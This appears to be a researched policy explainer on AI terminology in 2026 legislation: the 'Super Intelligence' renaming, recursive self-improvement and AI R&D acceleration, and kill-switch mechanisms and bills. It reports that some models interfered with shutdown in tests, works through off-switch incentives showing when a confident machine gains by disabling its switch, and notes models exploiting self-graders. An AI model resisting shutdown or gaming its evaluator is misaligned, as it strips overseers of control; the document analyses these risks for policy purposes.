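Little of this disobeys the order, because existing documents such as the framework keep their titles. The State Department's own instructions extend the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but leave legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Trump has nevertheless become less patient. He has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and in late October he promised to ban the term from relevant federal documents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Plan To Ban 'Artificial Intelligence'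 Term In Federal Documents* (2026).

The White House has also applied the new name retroactively. Its fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", though that administration gave none of its policies that name. The SI.gov home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the Genesis Mission of November 2025 as an "SI-for-Science initiative", though the mission predates the renaming by ten months. A later reader could easily conclude from this page that the government was already working on superintelligence in 2025.

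The same page includes the sentence "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." In the order's sense of the term, the country has had superintelligence for decades, so the author presumably meant a race to have the best AI. In the researchers' sense, the sentence commits the government to building what Sanders wants to prohibit. Trump wrote in November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". A voter who heard that, and then heard Sanders call for a ban on superintelligence, would naturally assume that the two men were on opposite sides of the same question. They do disagree about a lot, but someone could support AI in general, which is what Trump's words literally mean, and also support a ban on machines that greatly exceed the best humans.

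### What a name does to people's judgment

Policymakers and researchers already used the term "AI" differently before the order. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers favored definitions based on a system's technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking or behavior. Krafft and colleagues point out that technical definitions cover more of the systems already in use, while comparisons with humans better fit hypothetical future machines. They worry that policymakers who define AI by comparison with humans will neglect the harm today's systems do.

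Section 9401(3) defines AI in technical terms that cover ordinary systems, but the order's new name for it invites a comparison with people. An official who reads only the name will think of something far cleverer than a person, rather than ordinary systems like the bookshop's. If Krafft and colleagues are right about the effect of such comparisons, the new name could draw attention away from hiring software and spam filters, even though the definition covers them.

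Experiments suggest that changing a system's label can change people's opinion of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they described a decision-making system using different terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected the properties participants attributed to the system, such as complexity, and their evaluations of it, such as how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues conclude that people who communicate about these systems could choose terms strategically to influence the public.

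The studies did not test the term "Super Intelligence", so the size and even the direction of its effect are uncertain. "Super" might make people trust a benefits agency's software more because it sounds competent, or it might frighten them. It could do both if people thought the software was capable and for that reason did not want it deciding their case. Most people who deal with a federal agency will see the name and never look up section 9401(3), so the studies do give a reason to doubt that the renaming is harmless just because the legal definition is the same.

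### Polls about superintelligence

Wording matters even more in a poll, where people may have only a few seconds to interpret the question. Before signing the order, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, Stanciuc reports. Despite their number, the voters do not represent the public, because they were followers of the president who chose to take part. The poll also left out "artificial intelligence", so anyone who preferred the old name could only pick one of the replacements or abstain. The result therefore shows which of the two new names these voters preferred, but not whether they wanted a new name.

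The main figure from a more careful survey can still be misread. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The 64% includes both people who would permit superhuman AI next year if it passed a convincing safety test and people who would forbid it forever. A politician who cited the figure as support for a permanent ban would therefore be overstating the evidence. The phrase "proven safe and controllable" probably raises agreement too, because few people would say that a company should release something dangerous first and check it afterwards. A question that mentioned a downside of waiting, such as a delay to new medicines, would probably get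 a lower figure, but it would be slanted in the other direction.

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, and a respondent who thought of them might see no reason to stop. The survey's results probably combine answers based on different meanings of the word, as would the results of any poll that used it without defining it.

Since September 2026, pollsters who ask whether the government should ban superintelligence have faced another problem. Some people will think of a machine that outperforms all of humanity, and others of what the president calls SI, which includes the chatbots they already use. Opposition to a ban could therefore rise without anybody changing their mind about the machines it targets. A pollster could measure the effect by asking half the sample about "superintelligence" and the other half about "AI that greatly exceeds the best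 humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". If the two halves gave very different answers, the answers about "superintelligence" would be a poor guide to what people think of the bill.

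## Recursive self-improvement: from self-editing programs to automated AI research

People use "recursive self-improvement" for many ways in which AI improves AI, from a chatbot that corrects its own draft to an AI that designs its successor without human help. A law against "recursive self-improvement" could therefore ban either a common chatbot feature or something no AI has yet done.

### Five kinds of self-improvement

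In the weakest kind of self-improvement, a model revises its own answer. For example, a chatbot asked how much tax someone owes might draft an answer, criticize it and write another. The model's weights stay the same, so the next person to ask gets no benefit, and even the first may not get much. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improvement. One of them, a study of literary translation by nine models, found that revision mostly improved fluency and did less for accuracy. Another found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make an answer worse.

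A system can also change its tools or instructions. The tax chatbot might detect that it keeps using last year's rates and add a standing instruction to look up the current ones. Every later user benefits, though its weights stay the same.

A developer can go further and train a model on data that the model itself produced. For example, the model writes many solutions to each math problem in a set, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest, which changes its weights. Chen and colleagues find that this works where a program can check the answers, as in math and coding, and works less well elsewhere.

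In a still stronger form, AI does the AI research and people review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 case in which a team of AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

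In the strongest kind of self-improvement, AI proposes, tests and applies the improvements, and nobody reviews them. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a version of this, in which an AI can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues classify all these methods by what the system improves and who checks the result. The system may improve its behavior in use, its weights, the research process, or the evaluator (whatever decides that one version is better than another). A person may review every change, an automatic test may check the changes while people audit the outcomes, or there may be no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe automatic tests with people auditing. These papers may not be representative of the most advanced work, because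 companies do much of it and the survey could cover only what they publish.

A process that runs without people is not necessarily alarming. A chess program that learns by playing against itself needs nobody to review its games, but the rules of chess decide who won, so it can only get better at chess. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement". In "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard. A student who sets their own exam can get a better grade by studying or by writing easier questions. The survey reports that models that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader.

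Neither test would work well alone in a statute. A ban on any self-improvement without human review would cover the chess program, while a ban on systems that change their own standard would not cover a fully automated laboratory that aimed for higher scores on the same benchmarks every year.

Other researchers put the boundary elsewhere. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) separates improvement on a single task from lasting improvement of a system, and both from recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) looks at whether the research process gets better. An agent that finds a cheaper way to train a model has improved the model but is no better at research. On this view, recursion starts only when the agent improves how it does research. It is unclear, according to the paper, how well such loops work on frontier AI research.

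### The older picture of one program rewriting itself

The popular image of recursive self-improvement is older than any of these methods. In 1965 Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, which would design better ones still, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI", which would understand its own source code well enough to improve it, then use each improvement to find more. He thought it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours.

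Today's models are not much like self-editing programs. A programmer could read the code that runs a model, but the model's abilities are in its weights, which are numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A model can't make itself much smarter by correcting a few of these numbers, because there is generally no known way to tell which ones to correct. To get a much better model, a company usually trains a successor, which can take months and a large data center. The word "self" is misleading because the improvement is in a series of models and the company that builds them.

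Good's argument still holds after this change, because it requires only that a machine design a better machine, not that it edit itself. But Good did not show how long each new design would take. Each generation of machines would be better at research but would face harder problems, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the problems got harder faster than the machines got better, progress would slow down.

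### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned this into a calculation in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total must quadruple to double efficiency.

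In general, doubling efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But each doubling also starts with twice as many AI researchers, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). This factor is below 1 if r is above 1, so the loop speeds up, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

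Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is about the pace Forethought estimates for recent years, when people did the research.

| Value of r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take just over three years if r is 1.2 and almost 27 years if r is 0.7. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 55 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Forethought expects r to fall toward zero as software approaches the limit of what the hardware can do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

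Self-improvement that slows over time could still be fast at first. Millions of AI systems doing research might complete the first doubling in one month instead of six. Forethought calculates that with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down.

The estimates of r that Forethought cites fall on both sides of 1, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, and the estimate uses the number of researchers as a proxy for the amount of research. Allowing for kinds of progress that these estimates leave out, Forethought guesses that r is now between 1 and 4.

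All of these figures come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range includes both an explosion and a fizzle, so the calculation identifies what needs to be measured but does not settle which would happen.

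### Experiments and training time as bottlenecks

Even software research depends on hardware, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. Ten times as many researchers could choose those 100 more carefully, but they couldn't run 1,000.

Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Extra researchers could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

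Training time is a separate problem. If each generation of AI researchers takes months to train, the next one cannot start work until training ends, however capable the current one is. Forethought answers that developers could spend part of any efficiency gain on speed. With a 30-fold gain, they could make a training run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But that holds only if large efficiency gains continue, which is the point in dispute.

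Adding AI researchers also brings diminishing returns, because researchers working in parallel will often try the same idea. A thousand of them will not make discoveries a thousand times as fast as one. Davidson and Houlden include this effect in a follow-up model, along with how far software is from its limits and how large the initial speed-up is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence about the early part of the loop, in which AI speeds up human researchers, became available on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount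 and AI use.

Their main measure was an index of model capability based on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

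Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to AI's other work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress rose from 100 points a year to 200, for instance, AI would account for about 80 of the extra 100. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's report that its staff made the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview, the powerful model it restricted in April 2026, "without significant aid" from the AI available at the time.

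Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

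Even if the figure of two is exactly right, it does not show that r is above 1. A company that adopts a better tool may move to a faster pace and stay there. In a self-reinforcing loop, the pace would keep rising as each new model did more of the research. A single year of faster progress is consistent with either pattern.

### Why code is not research

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

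Neither number means that research goes eight times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 22.5, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could be at most twice as fast, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

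The figure may still be more informative than this example suggests. A commenter on Kwa's forum post about it notes that if researchers spent half their time coding and were strictly limited by their other work, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Yet Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much. Either they have found worthwhile uses for the extra code, or much of it is worth less than the code they used to write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, assumes that each line is as good as before and finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. His conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

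The company also surveyed 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a broader survey, METR (2026) found that participants said AI tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated the benefit. METR (2026) had already criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

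Researchers can become much more productive while overall progress speeds up only modestly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become two to three times as fast to double a company's overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas have already been found, but calls it very uncertain.

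### The companies' own thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once their models reach certain abilities. These frameworks contain some of the most practical definitions available because they have to specify when AI has sped up AI research enough to matter. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, as Cotra describes it, this threshold is met only if the company observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

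| Framework | What crosses the threshold | Must AI work without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | No |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | A model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | No |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not necessarily |
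| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | Yes, for that team's work |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows give the 2025 wording, and companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's framework describes its "Critical" level as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research, and this level is the closest to the popular idea. But people working with very good tools could meet the level's speed test.

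A doubled rate of progress would meet Anthropic's number but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company could argue that it has not done so yet because METR measured only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's policy refers to overall progress.

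A threshold at exactly two also makes small differences look important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. A confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, which is 0.03 below the threshold, while METR's later confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

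### AI that helps to build AI, and AI that improves itself without us

Today's practice is far from a closed loop. If everyone at an AI company went on vacation for a year and left the computers running, they would be far more likely to return to roughly the same models than to much better ones. Much better models would mean that AI can improve itself without people, rather than only help them build AI. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life".

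According to Anthropic, AI mainly lacks judgment about which problems to work on and which results to trust. The company tested this by picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. Its best model in April 2026 was given only the work up to that point and suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

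Much of the current evidence on recursive self-improvement is about AI helping a company's staff work faster, though many people who hear the term probably picture AI improving itself without people. The term is used for both, sometimes in the same document. Anthropic's essay is titled "When AI builds itself", but most of it is about people using Claude. When Representative Casar calls for a ban on recursive self-improvement, a voter may think of a machine that has escaped human direction, while an engineer may wonder whether using a coding assistant would still be legal.

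A ban on closed loops alone would apply to little or nothing that leading companies are known to do today, while a ban on AI R&D automation, which includes research that people still review, would cover the daily work of Anthropic and probably of every other leading developer. A company may also move from reviewed research to a closed loop gradually, with no clear point of transition. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and the obvious way to relieve its overworked human reviewers is to let them check less. A statute that required "human review" would need to define how much checking that involves, including whether approving 500 changes an hour would qualify.

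## Kill switch: five different ways of stopping an AI system

No large AI model has the kill switch that people commonly picture, a single button that turns it off everywhere and for good. Such a model may run on thousands of chips in several data centers, and anyone with access to its weights can copy them like any other file. People use the term "kill switch" for at least five ways of stopping an AI system, and sometimes for things that don't stop one at all.

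In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and CNBC described the pledges in a headline as including a "kill switch". The companies had promised to set limits on severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. A company could keep that promise about future models and still have no quick way to stop a model that millions of people were already using.

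Bills that do require a way to stop AI can be vague too. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The five mechanisms differ in who would trigger them and what they would shut off.

| Mechanism | Who holds it | What it stops | What it cannot reach |
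|---|---|---|---|
| A user's stop control | The person using or overseeing the system | One task or one installation | The same model anywhere else |
| Ending access | The developer or a hosting company | Use by one customer, or by all of them | The company's own use of the model |
| Full shutdown | The developer | Training, and every copy the developer controls | Copies on other people's computers |
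| Cutting power or chips | The data center's operator | Whatever runs on that hardware | Copies in other places |
| Corrigibility | Nobody, because it is a property of the model | Nothing by itself, but it keeps the model from resisting the other four | Faults in the switches themselves |

### A user's stop control

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to reorder drugs, and the agent starts ordering far too much insulin. A pharmacist notices and clicks "stop". The agent halts, but the same model keeps ordering drugs for 300 other hospitals. Stopping the one agent is enough if the error came from the hospital's stock records. But if the model caused it, the same error could occur at the other hospitals, where a pharmacist at each would also have to notice it and stop the agent.

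Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a control of this kind for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters because stopping abruptly can be dangerous, for example if a surgical robot goes limp halfway through an incision.

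The article was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, it will not require anyone to be able to stop a model everywhere.

A stop control also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. If the agent places 50 orders a minute and the pharmacist takes ten minutes to see the problem, it will have placed 500 orders by the time she stops it.

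### Ending access

Most customers of an AI company don't have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the company runs or rents, so the company can cut off a single customer, such as a hospital, or shut down the whole service. Cutting off access is the most familiar of the five mechanisms because AI companies already suspend customers who break their terms.

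Closing every customer's account does not stop the model's work inside the company. If the danger came from AI agents doing research on their own successor, those agents would keep running, and the closures would free up more chips for them.

News reports and politicians often call it a shutdown when people lose access to an AI system. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Export laws control who may receive a technology, so the department presumably restricted access to the models rather than making Anthropic stop running every copy.

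### Full shutdown

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was more exact. It defined "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, any covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives the developer controlled, such as versions it had adapted for particular customers. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, with a separate rule for models built on top of them. Before it began training, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

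The reference to training means that ending access would not have been enough. A company whose only switch disconnected customers would have broken the law, because its unfinished models and internal research agents would have kept running.

The word "controlled" mattered as much as "shutdown", because a developer may not control every copy of its model. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download. If 50,000 people download a model, their copies will still work after the developer deletes its own copy and closes its website.

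Critics of SB 1047 feared that its shutdown duty would extend to downloaded copies of a model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on one if somebody could later switch it off. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the duty covered only models in the developer's control, and amendments made this explicit.

Wiener's reply answered Li's objection but raised another, that a developer could shrink the set of copies it had to be able to stop by giving the weights away. The duty also did not cover stolen weights, or a model that had copied itself onto someone else's computer, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask for a kill switch.

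A legislature could require developers to be able to stop every copy of a model, wherever it is. No developer of a conventional open-weight model could comply, so this would amount to a ban on releasing the weights of large models, and it would be more honest to debate it as one. Or the legislature could accept that a shutdown duty ends where the developer's control ends, and require any safety checks before release, while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. Supporters of open weights would add that outside copies can be useful in an emergency, because a hospital that runs its own copy keeps its drug-ordering system when the developer shuts down the copies it controls.

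### Cutting power or chips

A very large model needs many expensive chips, so most copies that could do serious work run in data centers. A data center's operator can disconnect these copies even if the developer objects or doesn't know they exist. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which certain customers trained or ran models.

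Cutting power to a whole data center is a crude way to stop an AI system, because the building may also hold a bank's records and a city's emergency dispatch software. The operator could instead stop only the machines of the customer running the model, but it would first have to identify that customer, and cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers compute. If the model ran in three countries, somebody would have to persuade three operators and possibly three governments.

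Switching off a data centre's chips leaves the model's weights on disk, so an operator could restore the power a week later and restart the same model with the same faults. Shutting down data centres also would not stop smaller open-weight models, which can run on an office computer.

### Corrigibility

All these switches work better if the AI does not interfere with them. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

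An AI needs only a goal, not a fear of death, to resist being switched off, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if it is shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is switched off.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that meets four requirements. It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also makes sure that any new system it builds can be corrected. Corrigibility is narrower than alignment, since a corrigible AI may have bad goals as long as it lets people stop it.

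The requirements are hard to satisfy with a scoring rule. If a machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down after somebody presses its button, it does better by keeping people away from the button. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, it does better by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If they set both scores at 10, it gains nothing by interfering, but also nothing by telling anyone that the button's wire has come loose.

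Soares and colleagues analyze a more sophisticated version of the equal-scores approach, which adjusts the machine's reward so that it is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. They find that this version also gives the machine no reason to keep the button working, and they leave the problem unsolved.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues made the machine unsure what people want, so that it learns something useful from a person's decision to switch it off.

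The machine in this game can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. In the example below, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value the action has and blocks it if it is harmful.

| Choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is harmful (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
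| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

Deferring is best because it leaves the choice to a person, who removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. A machine that maximized expected value would therefore leave its off switch alone, even without a rule about off switches.

The result depends on how uncertain the machine is and how good the person's judgment is. Suppose instead that the machine is certain the action is worth +10, and that the person wrongly stops good actions one time in five. Deferring to the person is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, while acting at once is worth 10. The machine does better by acting without asking and, if it can, by disabling the switch.

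Suppose the machine assigns probability p to the action being good, and the person wrongly blocks a fifth of good actions and wrongly allows a fifth of harmful ones. Deferring is then worth 8p − 4(1 − p), or 12p − 4, and acting at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. The crossover point between these cases is p = 8/9, or about 89%, above which acting is worth more than deferring. At the original 60%, deferring is still worth 3.2 and is the best choice. At 95%, deferring is worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5.

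If the machine's certainty is justified, nothing has gone wrong, because the person was about to block something good. But a machine that is wrongly certain will reach the same conclusion by the same calculation. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with mistaken assumptions about people's preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down. People want an off switch largely for cases where the machine is confident and mistaken, which is when its incentive to allow shutdown is weakest.

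Today's language models do not calculate expected values this way before each action, so the game cannot predict what a particular model will do. But it does explain why a designer might not want to rely on a machine's own estimate of how good people's judgment is. The alternative is a machine that stops when told to, whatever it calculates, but Soares and colleagues had already found such a machine hard to specify.

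A statute could require corrigibility, but inspectors would have no simple way to check it. They can test whether a switch disconnects a server. However, a model that accepts shutdown in 1,000 tests might still resist in a situation the tests left out. Legislators have so far mostly regulated the switch, although the Sanders bill would also make subverting shutdown a banned trait.

### Two federal bills with one nickname

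Congress had two "kill switch" bills in 2026, and they are easy to confuse. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) dates from July 23, and its sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill in the news in September was Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which headlines also called a "kill switch" bill, as in *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026).

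Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On September 16 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the offer as a further delay.

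Paul's question is about how to define an "advanced AI model", Kennedy's phrase for what his bill covered. A high enough threshold would exclude the prescription software. Paul also objected to the procedure, telling reporters it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Kennedy himself saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything.

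The two bills differ most in who may decide to use the switch. Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the companies, while the House bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act.

### What the House bill would require

The sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses the words "kill switch" only in its title. Under the text, a covered company must be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and "shut down such technology". The company must also report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

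The bill doesn't define "shut down". Since it lists stopping inference and ending access separately, a court would probably conclude that shutting down means something more, perhaps stopping training as well. SB 1047 avoided that argument by defining what a shutdown includes.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. The amount of computing needed to reach this limit therefore depends on the market price. If prices fell by a fifth, computing that had cost $120 million would cost only $96 million, and a system developed with it could fall outside the bill without becoming any less capable.

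The company must also offer the system to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A developer that used its most powerful model only for its own research would therefore not be covered for that model, and neither would a developer that only published its model's weights. A large cloud company that rented out the same open-weight model might be covered, even though it did not develop it.

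The revenue test could exempt new models at first. A model that went on sale in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means that particular model, its developer would not have to be able to stop it until 2027 at the earliest, and by then a newer model might have replaced it. If the phrase means all of the company's large models together, the problem mostly disappears. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and to consider how developers make their weights available, so a regulation could fix some of these gaps.

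### When the government could give an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage; concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

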